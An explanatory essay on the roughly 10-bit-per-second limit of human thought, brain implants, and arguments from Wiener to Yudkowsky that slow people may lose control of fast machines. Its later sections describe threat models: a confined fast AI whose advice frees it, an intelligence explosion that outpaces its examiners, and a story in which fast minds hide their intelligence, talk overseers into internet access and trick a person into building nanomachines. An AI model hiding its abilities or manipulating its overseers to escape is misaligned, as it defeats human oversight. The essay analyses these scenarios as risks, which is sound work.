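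A cuber has to remember the cube for only a few seconds. In the memory sport of speed cards, contestants look through a shuffled deck and must recall its order after five minutes. A deck has about 2<sup>226</sup> possible orders, and the record holder in 2018 needed 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits per second. The main results of the review are:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
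| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft | 10 |
| Fitts's movement tasks | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorizing a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognizing drawings of objects | 30–50 |

The three highest entries may overstate how much a person can take in. Zheng and Meister point out that the speech figure still includes much of the redundancy. They calculated the reading rate from eye movements, assuming seven to nine letters per glance, which would mean 340 to 540 words per minute, far above Brysbaert's average. The figure for drawings comes from a 1956 experiment in which people saw sixteen drawings for half a second and most people recognized two. If recognizing a drawing counts as choosing among a thousand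 common nouns, that is 20 bits in half a second, but nobody showed that a person can keep up that rate for a minute.

*The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* gives a lower estimate, 3 to 4 bits per second, for controlled decisions. Ten bits per second is best read as an order of magnitude, and Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives the usual range as about 5 to 20.

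People with exceptional memories don't seem to exceed the limit either. One artist draws whole cities after a helicopter flight. Zheng and Meister generously assume that after 45 minutes in the air he draws 1,000 buildings correctly, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, which would still be only about 4 bits per second. A 1970 report of a woman who could memorize patterns of 10,000 dots implies about 100 bits per second, but Zheng and Meister found no later study that supported it.

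### One train of thought at a time

The senses take in far more. A cone, one of the eye's color-sensing cells, can signal about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in one eye could together signal about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister round this to 10<sup>9</sup> and divide by 10. They call the result, a hundred million, perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science.

The number depends on where one measures. The retina already compresses the image, and the million fibers of one optic nerve carry at most about 100 million bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a lower estimate of 10 million, scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs. The 10<sup>9</sup> figure is also a capacity, which the cones would reach only with bright light and fast, varied motion. With the guinea-pig estimate, the ratio drops to a million, which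 is still far too large to be explained by how slowly fingers move.

Part of the explanation is that the senses work in parallel, while deliberate thought seems to do one thing at a time. At a party, people can follow only one conversation at a time. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although examining them all at once would be a huge advantage. When two tasks compete, the second has to wait. If people could think a thousand thoughts at once, each at 10 bits per second, the gap between what the senses take in and what thought handles would be a thousand times smaller, but most of the puzzle would remain.

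Zheng and Meister go through several explanations and find none of them sufficient. A single neuron sends about two bits with each electrical pulse, and a fiber in the optic nerve can time its pulses to within a millisecond, which counts against the idea that neurons are so noisy that the brain has to average over many of them. Psychologists have often assumed that tasks compete for a scarce resource in the brain, without saying what it is. The resource is unlikely to be neurons, because a realistic model of a simple decision needs 2,000 of them, and the human prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, has enough to run 5,000 fruit flies.

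Another possible answer comes from evolution. Early nervous systems steered an animal toward food, which it could approach from only one place and in only one direction at a time. If thinking is a kind of movement through ideas, it may have inherited this restriction. Memory champions seem to fit the idea, since they store lists of digits by imagining a walk past familiar places. *Human Consciousness* makes the related argument that conscious thought is hidden behavior and is serial for the same reason that a person can't turn left and right at once. The evolutionary account explains why a serial brain was good enough for a jellyfish-like ancestor, but not why a brain with billions of neurons is still serial.

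Meister's own guess, in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, is that the prefrontal cortex needs its billion neurons to reroute information every few hundred milliseconds. He gives the example of a driver who looks from the windshield to the mirrors to the speedometer and needs a different ten bits from each. Most experiments wouldn't reveal this rerouting, because the person or animal repeats one simple task.

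### Movements that nobody thinks about

Zheng and Meister count only the differences that matter to a task. Hitting a different key counts, but holding a key down for 92 milliseconds instead of 91 doesn't. Without this rule, the number of bits would have no limit, since one could always measure a finger's position more finely.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the argument for the 10-bits-per-second estimate "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. But he objected in The New York Times that it leaves out the signals that keep people upright when they stand, walk or trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate." He and Andrew Pruszynski repeated the objection in their 2025 paper, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. As Xie and Alanwar summarize it, the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought, but the unconscious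 control of movement uses most neurons and carries most of a person's information.

Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, estimates about 465 bits per second for posture alone. It takes 14 groups of joints, allows each ten positions, and samples them ten times a second. The estimate is too high because it treats every position as equally likely. A knee is usually close to where it was a tenth of a second ago, and its position depends on what the hip is doing. Ignoring this is like counting 4.7 bits for every letter the typist types. But keeping one's balance is a task in which small corrections matter, so the true figure could well be above ten bits per second.

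Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, offers a way to reconcile the two views. Someone turning a Rubik's cube makes a few choices a second, such as which face to turn next. The grip, muscle forces and corrections from touch all help carry out that choice, and the spinal cord, the body and the cube itself determine much of the detail. On this account, ten bits per second is the rate at which people make choices and excludes the work of carrying them out.

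The objection refutes the claim that the whole brain runs at 10 bits per second, but it barely affects the figure for reading a report or deciding on an answer. It is less clear how far the objection applies to learning. A child learning to ride a bicycle constantly receives small corrections, and no one has shown how many of them have a lasting effect.

### What stays after a lifetime

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), Thomas Landauer used experiments on memory for texts and pictures to estimate how fast people store information and how fast they lose it. His estimates of what an adult has learned and kept were around 10<sup>9</sup> bits, or 125 megabytes.

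Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi did the same for a single skill in *Humans Store about 1.5 Megabytes of Information during Language Acquisition* (2019). They added up what an adult speaker of English must know and got about 12.5 million bits. By their count, the meanings of some 40,000 words take up about 12 million bits, the sounds of those words 400,000, and grammar fewer than a thousand. The figure for meanings is the least certain because it depends on an assumption about how finely people distinguish one meaning from another.

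If people kept everything they took in at 10 bits per second, they would learn the 12.5 million bits of a language in two weeks. Learning it takes most of childhood, so the rate of intake can't be the main limit. Much of what a child hears is repeated or already familiar, and the child must work out a word's meaning from many uses, so faster intake wouldn't necessarily shorten the process.

Zheng and Meister use their rate to set an upper limit on how much information a person can take in over a lifetime. A person who absorbed 10 bits every second, day and night, for 100 years would have about 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> bits, just under 4 gigabytes. The genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes. They compare this with the brain's storage capacity. The brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between neurons, and the strength of each can hold about 5 bits, for a total of roughly 50 terabytes.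 The brain therefore seems to have about ten thousand times more storage than it needs, so it can store information inefficiently.

Zheng and Meister argue that the brain learns little from images that pass over the eye unnoticed, so counting them would barely raise the 4-gigabyte estimate. They cite an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes and their visual cortex partly rewired itself to match. Edges normally come at all angles, a range of 180 degrees, but the kittens saw a range of about 40 degrees. Even if their brains adjusted perfectly, they learned only log<sub>2</sub>(180/40), or about 2 bits. A few more numbers would describe the typical colors and textures of the world, because these are much the same everywhere in an image and the brain doesn't have to learn them separately for each spot.

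The sounds of a language fit this reply. Babies become tuned to them in their first year without trying, and Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that they amount to only about 750 bits. But the kitten calculation covers only general statistics. It leaves out specifics, such as what a neighbor's face looks like or how a wet road differs from a dry one, and people learn many of these without effort. Zheng and Meister accept that unnoticed learning could in principle exceed their limit, but say nobody has made a convincing case for how.

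### A child's eyes and a model's text

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, counts the data that enters through the eyes and gets a very different number. In a December 2023 post quoted in Business Today's *‘Humans get a lot smarter than that’*, he estimated that a two-year-old has been awake for 32 million seconds and has 2 million optic nerve fibers, each carrying about 10 bytes per second. That makes 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, thirty times the text used to train a typical large language model. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reproduces a later version, in which a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in fifty times as much data as the biggest models were trained on.

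The advantage has since disappeared from LeCun's own figures. In November 2026 the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, reported an interview in which he put the optic nerves at 2 megabytes per second, a tenth of the earlier rate. Over 16,000 hours this comes to about 100 terabytes, roughly the same as his new figure for the text used to train a large model. The lower rate is the better figure because it is close to the guinea-pig estimate for two eyes. LeCun still concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

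At Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second, the same 16,000 hours would give the child 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of LeCun's total. Both figures can be right because they measure different things. If a ball rolls under a sofa, the optic nerves carry signals about the carpet, the wallpaper and the light over and over, and LeCun's total counts all of it. But the child could tell someone afterwards that the ball is under the sofa in a handful of bits.

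LeCun's count bears on how children's sample efficiency compares with a language model's. Children learn from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs, but they also spend years watching the things those words refer to, so word counts alone understate the data they learn from. LeCun argues that the repetition in video is useful because a system that learns by predicting needs regularities to find.

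Still, the amount of data that reaches the eyes doesn't measure how much a person learns. LeCun's own proposed system, JEPA, ignores visual detail that it could never predict and keeps only the structure of the scene, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. Nobody knows what share of a child's 100 terabytes would remain after such filtering. People born blind are a harder problem for the argument, because they receive none of this data and become as intelligent as anyone else. Xie and Alanwar report that the ideas people born blind have of the shape, size and texture of animals largely agree with those of sighted people, and differ most on color. Blind people have touch and hearing, so they don't learn from words alone, but those senses carry much less data than the eyes.

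Zheng and Meister's rate matters more for what an adult can do with a machine, because it limits how fast someone can read a program's output, judge it and answer. By Le's figures, a person who read eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read 10 trillion tokens, the size of a typical training set a few years ago.

### Brain implants as a remedy

Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink partly to close this gap. In 2018 he described its purpose as "a high-bandwidth interface to the brain" that would let people live in symbiosis with AI, and complained that fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister call the belief behind this the Musk illusion. A person could think any of a thousand things in the next second, so it feels as if all of them were already there, ready to be communicated. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and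 that he could just as well use a telephone. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

So far the measured rates are below what healthy people achieve with their hands or voices:

- An implant that decoded imagined handwriting in 2021 produced 90 characters per minute, or 1.5 bits per second.
- A speech implant in 2023 reached 62 words per minute, about 5 bits per second and half the rate of the fast typist.
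- Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, had reached 8 bits per second moving a cursor, which is within the range of people using a mouse.

Devices that stay outside the skull are slower. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people managed 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second with the Brainfingers system and 4.8 to 6.4 with a mouse. Another kind of device flashes the rows and columns of a 36-character grid and detects the brain's response when the character the user wants lights up. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* calculates that each choice is worth 5.17 bits and takes at least 1.5 to 3 seconds, so even a perfect version would stay under 3.5 bits per second. Shannon's figure for English counts fewer bits when the next letter is predictable. The cursor and grid tests don't make that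 adjustment, so their rates are only roughly comparable with those for typing.

These numbers don't show whether Musk is wrong. They have been rising, and all of them come from early devices, mostly with users who are paralyzed. Jiang also points out that every measurement of the human limit comes from people using a natural body, so plans or meanings could still form in the mind faster than that limit. The cube and card feats are evidence against this, since people seem to take in information no faster than they give it out, but they don't measure thought directly.

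Even if an implant could read much more, the user would have to confirm that the output was what they meant to say. A word may be active in the brain because someone is about to say it, has just read it, or has decided to keep it to themselves. Jiang expects large gains at first, from bypassing damaged nerves and correcting errors, and smaller ones later, as the time people need to form and confirm an intention becomes the limit. A good prediction program could raise the number of words per minute, as autocomplete does, but the words it can predict carry little information.

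Paradromics draws a different conclusion from the low number. It argues that implants should carry far more than ten bits per second, because the brain has no single inner region to plug into and rich sensation is part of thinking as well as raw material for it. The disagreement has practical consequences for blind people. Zheng and Meister note that patients with retinal implants have remained legally blind after decades of work, and they would rather have a computer describe the scene aloud. A spoken description would give a user the few facts needed to cross a room, but it wouldn't restore the experience of seeing and would be too slow for someone reaching for a moving object.

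Jiang thinks that stimulation through an implant might speed up learning by giving better feedback during practice. But Jiang doesn't think anyone could upload a skill such as playing the piano, because a pattern from one pianist's brain fits that pianist's hands, muscles and habits. The recipient would still have to practice with their own. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write facts directly into memory. Cook mentions in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (2026) that researchers have implanted memories without prior training. The experiments were in mice, and the memories were simple associations, such as avoiding a smell.

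## The first arguments that slow people cannot control fast machines, 1960 to 1993

People read a machine's output and decide what to do about it at roughly ten bits per second. In a lecture in December 1959, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that people could lose control of their machines because of this kind of slowness. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The journal *Science* published the lecture in May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*.

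He was attacking the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that its makers can therefore step in and change its course at any time. On these grounds, many dismissed the writer Samuel Butler, who had predicted in the 1860s that machines would come to dominate people.

### Wiener's argument

The lecture moves back and forth between examples and general remarks, but the argument about time comes down to four premises:

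1. Within a limited range of tasks, machines act much faster than people.
2. People may understand how a machine did a task only long after it has finished. They can probably work out anything a machine does sooner or later, but nothing guarantees that they will need less time than the machine did.
3. People control things by feedback. They watch what happens, compare it with what they want and correct the difference, so they need information while a correction can still help.
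4. Some of the things that machines do are irrevocable.

So people may be able to stop a machine but not learn in time that they should. As Wiener put it, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified." He mentions the fourth premise only in passing, but the conclusion depends on it, because if it were false, people could undo the damage afterwards.

Wiener's argument about speed doesn't require a clever machine. He wrote that machines often outdo people at particular tasks without exceeding their intelligence in any way, and he considered the brain far superior at the higher levels of logic. His second argument in the lecture is about intelligence, and it would apply to a slow machine too. He wrote that a slave owner wants slaves to be both clever and obedient, but that complete cleverness doesn't go with complete obedience.

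Wiener's simplest example of the argument about time is a car heading for a wall. By the time the driver has seen the wall and reacted, the car may already have hit it, even though the brakes work and the driver knows how to use them. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles and motor nerves may be sound but the brain doesn't receive information about the body's position. A patient with this disease can't stand up, just as a paralyzed patient can't.

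The delay can also come after people have noticed the problem. In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and can't make it stop. Wiener pointed out that if the boy had needed to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

For the second premise, Wiener relied on a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM. The program scored each possible move on factors such as command of the board, mobility and number of pieces, each with its own weight. From time to time it reviewed past games and changed the weights to favor the factors that had correlated with winning. The weights might change from 9, 4 and 4 to 10, 3 and 2, for example, and a trick that had beaten the program before might then fail. Wiener wrote that such programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Samuel's figure,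 in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), was 8 or 10 hours of machine playing time.

The checkers program is good evidence that designers can't always foresee what their machines will do. It is weaker evidence about control, because the program waits for its opponent to move, and losing a game does no lasting harm. Wiener's example of a bottle factory is closer to what he feared. The owner programs the factory for maximum output and may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

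### When people can react in time

Wiener's premises lead to a condition that applies to any machine. Control by reaction works only if

L < H

where L is the oversight lag (the time people need to notice, understand and act) and H is the time from the machine's first wrong step to the last moment at which an order to stop would still prevent irreversible harm.

To put numbers on Wiener's car, suppose a driver rounds a bend 40 meters from a wall. She needs 1.5 seconds to see it, grasp the danger and press the brake, which slows the car by 8 meters per second every second. At 54 km/h, the car needs 14 meters to stop. That leaves her 26 meters, or 1.7 seconds, to react, so she stops in time. At 72 km/h, a third faster, the car needs 25 meters to stop, which leaves her 15 meters, or 0.75 seconds. She brakes too late and hits the wall at about 56 km/h.

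The owner of the bottle factory could intervene too late even if his machines were slow. Suppose bankruptcy becomes unavoidable after five months. That is plenty of time to shut down a production line, but if the sales figures take six months to reach him, he will learn of the problem too late. Weekly figures would solve this without slowing down any machine. A pocket calculator works far too fast for anyone to follow, but it is harmless because nothing happens until someone acts on the answer.

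Wiener noticed that a process can also be too slow for the people in it to control. In the development of science, he wrote, fifty years are like a day in a person's life. A scientist who hopes that a discovery will do good sees only a small part of its effects and can correct very little.

Wiener also concluded that people's understanding of their machines should keep pace with what the machines can do. That is more than the condition requires. When a temperature alarm goes off, the operator of a chemical plant can shut down the reactor first and find out why afterwards. This shortens the lag but causes some unnecessary shutdowns. But someone has to know beforehand what to measure. Wiener made this point in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) about fail-safe devices, such as a pump that breaks down by emptying itself instead of exploding. He wrote that these devices protect people from dangers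 they understand but are of very little value against dangers that nobody has recognized.

If people can't react in time, they have to control the machine in advance. Wiener advised them to be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want, which he didn't think would be easy. W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" illustrates the difficulty. A father wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for the death of his son. According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, Wiener had already warned in 1949, in an article that *The New York Times* never printed, that machines would do what people ask and not what they ought to ask. Normally people don't have to state a goal completely, because they check the intermediate results and turn back if they don't like them. They would have to foresee everything if nobody could inspect the machine until it had finished.

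Wiener therefore wanted to keep people in the process. He wouldn't have liked to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle for taking over when it headed for a tree. The handle has the same weakness as the brake, since the passenger has to be watching the road and have time to use it. His proposal for translation avoids this weakness by having the machine offer several versions of a sentence and wait for an expert to choose one, although the expert's speed then limits how much can be translated.

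### Samuel's reply

Samuel, whose program had supplied Wiener's best example, answered in *Science* in September 1960. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Except when it malfunctions, which is rare, it puts out only what someone has put in. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or are derived from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. Samuel thought anyone who disagreed must believe either that magic exists or that people are as mechanical as machines and only imagine they have a will.

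Samuel's view is a good answer to Butler, and to the genies and slaves in Wiener's lecture, because a machine without wishes has no reason to rebel. It also keeps the responsibility with the people who write the programs.

It doesn't answer the argument about time, because none of the four premises requires the machine to have a will. A car has no will, but it can still hit the wall before the driver brakes. The factory owner goes bankrupt because the machines carry out his program.

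Samuel's reply also omits the difference between specifying a result and knowing it. A programmer can write a few lines of code that find the millionth prime number without knowing that it is 15,485,863. The program fully determines the answer, but the programmer learns it only by running the program. If the output were an action instead of a number, the programmer might learn of it only after it had happened. The gap is wider in today's neural networks, where programmers specify how training adjusts the weights but don't choose the weights themselves.

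Wiener took up the objection in *God and Golem, Inc.* He accepted that in one sense the designer had built in all of the checkers program's unexpected intelligence. But if Samuel had foreseen all its new habits, Wiener argued, he should have beaten it easily, and for a long time it beat him fairly consistently. Samuel was no expert at checkers. Nothing irreversible happened while he was losing, so he could get some more instruction and practice, and he started winning again.

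Samuel never accepted Wiener's view. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man." In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later worries as an almost paranoid obsession and his fears as largely unjustified. He thought that people who shared them were blaming the computer for human failings. In a draft of the same comments, he said computers were a million times faster than the brain, but he didn't consider what that might mean for control. The lack of a catastrophe by 1981 is evidence against Wiener only to the extent that people had let computers take irreversible actions before anyone could check them, and Samuel didn't discuss how common that was.

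### Good's intelligence explosion

Samuel's program adjusted its own weights, but a person still had to write the next program. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good considered what would happen if machines did that work too. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design another better still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

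Good cites B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with human intelligence was pointless because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine wouldn't pay. But he thought it fairly probable that at double the cost it could be ultraintelligent, and then it would be worth perhaps a million times as much to the world as the economist John Maynard Keynes. He added that he was uncertain whether this value would be positive or negative.

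The first step of the explosion nearly follows from the definition. If people can build a machine far better than they are at designing machines, it should be able to design a better one than they did. The later steps also assume that each machine is good enough at design to find the next improvement, which may be harder to find than the last. Good called the explosion unquestionable but gave no argument for this assumption, and he didn't estimate how long each step would take.

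The length of each step matters a great deal for control. Suppose people need six months to examine a new machine, the first machine takes a year to design its successor, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. New machines then appear after 12, 18, 21 and 22.5 months, and so on, approaching month 24. The examiners finish examining the second machine in month 18, just as the third appears. When they finish the third in month 24, there are in theory infinitely many more.

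In practice the steps couldn't keep getting shorter. If it takes at least three months to build and test a machine, the examiners fall behind by one machine every six months, so the problem remains but grows much more slowly. The examiners could also forbid each machine to build a successor until they had examined it, which would keep them from falling behind as long as everyone obeyed the rule.

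Good hoped the machine would explain how to control it, but people would still have to understand and check the explanation. He expected the machine to be good at ordinary language and able to teach its instructors rapidly. However, he also thought a person can't learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime. If a statement is a twenty-word sentence containing about 100 bits, ten million statements contain 10<sup>9</sup> bits, the same as Landauer's later estimate of what an adult has learned and kept.

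### Vinge's confined mind

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, thought that Good had understood the runaway growth in machine intelligence but hadn't followed it to its most disturbing consequence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) wrote that the machine Good described would no more be a tool of people than people are tools of rabbits. He expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030.

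The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines, either physically or with built-in rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge argued that physical confinement would fail even if the machine surpassed people only in speed. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house with only a limited data link to masters who thought a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that such a prisoner, over some years of the prisoner's own time, could come up with helpful advice that would incidentally set the prisoner free.

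| Time for the masters | Time for the confined mind |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 12 days |
| 1 minute | 1.9 years |
| 8 hours | 900 years |
| 1 week | 19,000 years |

If a master takes one minute to read and answer a message, the confined mind has almost two years to plan the next one. Unlike Wiener's driver, Vinge's masters have enough time to react, because nothing happens until they follow the advice. But even if they spend a week judging each piece of advice, the confined mind may have spent thousands of years preparing it.

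The advantage is smaller than the table suggests, because the confined mind gets so little information from outside. At a normal reading speed of 238 words per minute, the masters read about 125 words in one of the mind's years. The mind may have to wait years to test a guess about how they will react. Extra thinking time also helps it escape only if a way out exists.

The masters could protect themselves by following only advice they can check. Some advice is easy to check, such as the two prime factors of a large number, which may take very long to find but can be confirmed with a single multiplication. With advice on how to reorganize a hospital, the masters may learn whether it was good only after they have followed it. Refusing such advice would make them safer but the machine less useful. Vinge saw the same problem with Drexler's built-in rules. He thought rules strict enough to be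 safe would make a machine clearly less capable, and that competition would then favor more dangerous machines.

Vinge thought the quality of a machine's mind would matter more than its speed. He called a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity" and a better kind of mind "strong superhumanity", and he thought the second was the better guide to the future. To explain the distinction, he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

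The dog example shows that speed alone won't let a confined mind outwit its masters if it can't understand them. Wiener's argument still holds, because it doesn't require the machine to outwit anyone. A very fast machine with the intelligence of a dog could still crash a car before its owner reached the brake.

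## Neurons against transistors: estimates of digital thinking speed, 1988 to 2025

Vinge's example of a confined mind assumed that it thinks a million times faster than people. Whether a digital mind could think that fast depends partly on its hardware. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had already compared computer hardware with the brain in *Mind Children* (1988) to work out how much computation a brain does. Later writers compared the speed of single neurons and transistors, which gives a far larger difference.

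### How much computation a brain does

Moravec started with the retina because neuroscientists understood it better than any other large circuit in the human nervous system, and robot vision programs do a similar job. As Moravec (1998) explains in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer that does the retina's work must carry out

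1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10<sup>9</sup>

instructions per second. In 1988 he scaled this up by the number of neurons and got 10<sup>13</sup> for the whole brain. In the 1990s he scaled it by volume instead, since neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10<sup>14</sup>. His first attempt, in 1974, had come to 10<sup>12</sup>. Even that seemed horribly pessimistic to others in the field, as Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, because their computers managed only a million.

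In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) calculated a limit on the brain's computing speed from its energy supply. The brain uses about 25 watts, and he assumed that 10 of them do useful work. A nerve impulse needs about 5 × 10<sup>−15</sup> joules to travel one millimeter, and he estimated that it passes about one synapse per millimeter. That allows at most 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> synapse operations per second. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 computations per second to get 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> computations per second. Estimates for an upload, a working copy of a particular person's brain, are much higher. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) cites a range that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008.

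| Estimate | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Merkle, 1989 | at most 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, for an upload | 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> |

These estimates differ so much partly because they count different things. An instruction in a vision program does more than a signal crossing a synapse, and an upload has to reproduce details that thinking may not need. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that reviewed the methods, cautions that none of them directly gives the minimum computing power needed, since the most efficient way to do a task may not resemble the brain's way.

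The comparison also depends on the task. In 1873 William Shanks published 707 digits of π after several years of calculating by hand, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, estimated that the average computer of the time was a million times ahead of people at arithmetic and a million times behind them at perception and movement.

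Extra computing power can also increase thinking speed. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, the economist Robin Hanson assumes that an upload running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but roughly the same memory.

### Bostrom's comparison of the parts

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the speeds of biological and computer components, in a passage reprinted as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles per second, ten million times faster. Nerve fibers carry signals at up to 120 meters per second. Light, which can carry signals between processors, travels at 300 million meters per second, 2.5 million times faster.

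Bostrom illustrates how signal speed limits size by asking how large a brain could be if a signal had to travel between any two points and back within 10 milliseconds. A nerve signal moving at 120 meters per second covers 0.6 meters in half that time, so a ball-shaped brain could be at most 0.6 meters across, with a volume of 0.11 cubic meters. An electronic system with the same delay could fill 6.1 × 10<sup>17</sup> cubic meters, which is a ball about 1,050 kilometers across, the size of a dwarf planet, and would have far more room for parts. (This figure is consistent with the speed of light in glass fiber, which is about 30% slower than in empty space.)

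Bostrom wrote that the brain's total computing power still compared favorably with that of computers, although the best supercomputers had come within the range of plausible estimates for the brain.

### Advantages other than speed

Sotala groups the possible advantages of digital minds into four classes:

- **Hardware:** they can run faster, or do more at the same time.
- **Self-improvement:** they can rewrite their own algorithms, add specialized mental modules and change their motivation.
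- **Cooperation:** they can copy themselves, communicate better, transfer skills and perhaps cooperate perfectly.
- **Human handicaps:** they can avoid people's faulty rules of thumb, human-centered biases and socially motivated reasoning.

A mind that runs only 10% faster gains more than a month of extra thinking time every year. Sotala also describes a "speed explosion", in which digital researchers design faster computers and then run on them, as a hardware version of Good's intelligence explosion.

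By Amdahl's law, if 5% of a task can't be divided among processors, a thousand of them finish it only about 20 times faster than one. But they can often handle a bigger problem in the same time, and Sotala thinks a mind could use them as a larger working memory. Better algorithms can matter more than better hardware. On one production-planning problem, performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of about 1,000 from hardware and 43,000 from algorithms.

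Bostrom's list overlaps with Sotala's. Besides faster parts and signals, he lists several hardware advantages: more parts, more storage, greater reliability and a longer lifespan. He also lists advantages in software: programmers can easily edit a digital mind, it can be duplicated, its copies can share goals and memories, and it can have dedicated modules for fields such as engineering, much as people have for vision.

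According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is best at work they can divide. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't. He thought that each form could eventually produce the others. A speed superintelligence, for example, could use its speed to design a better mind, though Vinge's example of the fast dog suggests that speed might not be enough.

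### A year in 31 seconds

A mind sped up by Vinge's factor of a million would live through a year in about 31 seconds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, used this example in his book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). The neuroscientist Sam Harris brought the same factor to a larger audience in his TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016). He argued that electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine could do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work in a week.

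The arithmetic is right, but the factor of a million is an assumption about thinking speed. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* tries to derive it by supposing that special hardware could compute a thought in about a thousand clock cycles. At a billion cycles per second, that would be a million thoughts per second. The essay adds that, for such a mind, watching a person walk to work would be like watching grass grow. The estimate depends on the thousand-cycle figure, and nobody has built hardware that computes a human-level thought in so few cycles.

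### "That Alien Message"

*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a short story, gives the fullest picture of fast minds watching a slow world. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and people like Einstein are common. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one each second, and people treat each change as a bit. The changes stop after about a month and a half, by which time people have received 4,194,304 bits, roughly half a megabyte.

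Physicists and cryptographers spend ten years on the pattern before the next one arrives. They work out that it is a picture from a universe with different dimensions, and use the later pictures to infer that universe's laws of motion. After thousands of years they see creatures with tentacles trying to teach them the word for "rock". They conclude that their own universe is a simulation on an alien computer and that the aliens are not very intelligent.

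The people hide their intelligence and study the aliens' psychology. Eventually they talk the aliens into giving them internet access. They break into other computers, solve the aliens' version of protein folding, and trick someone into mixing the contents of vials that came in the mail. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better ones, until the people can act in the aliens' world at a reasonable speed. From the start of communication, this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the people.

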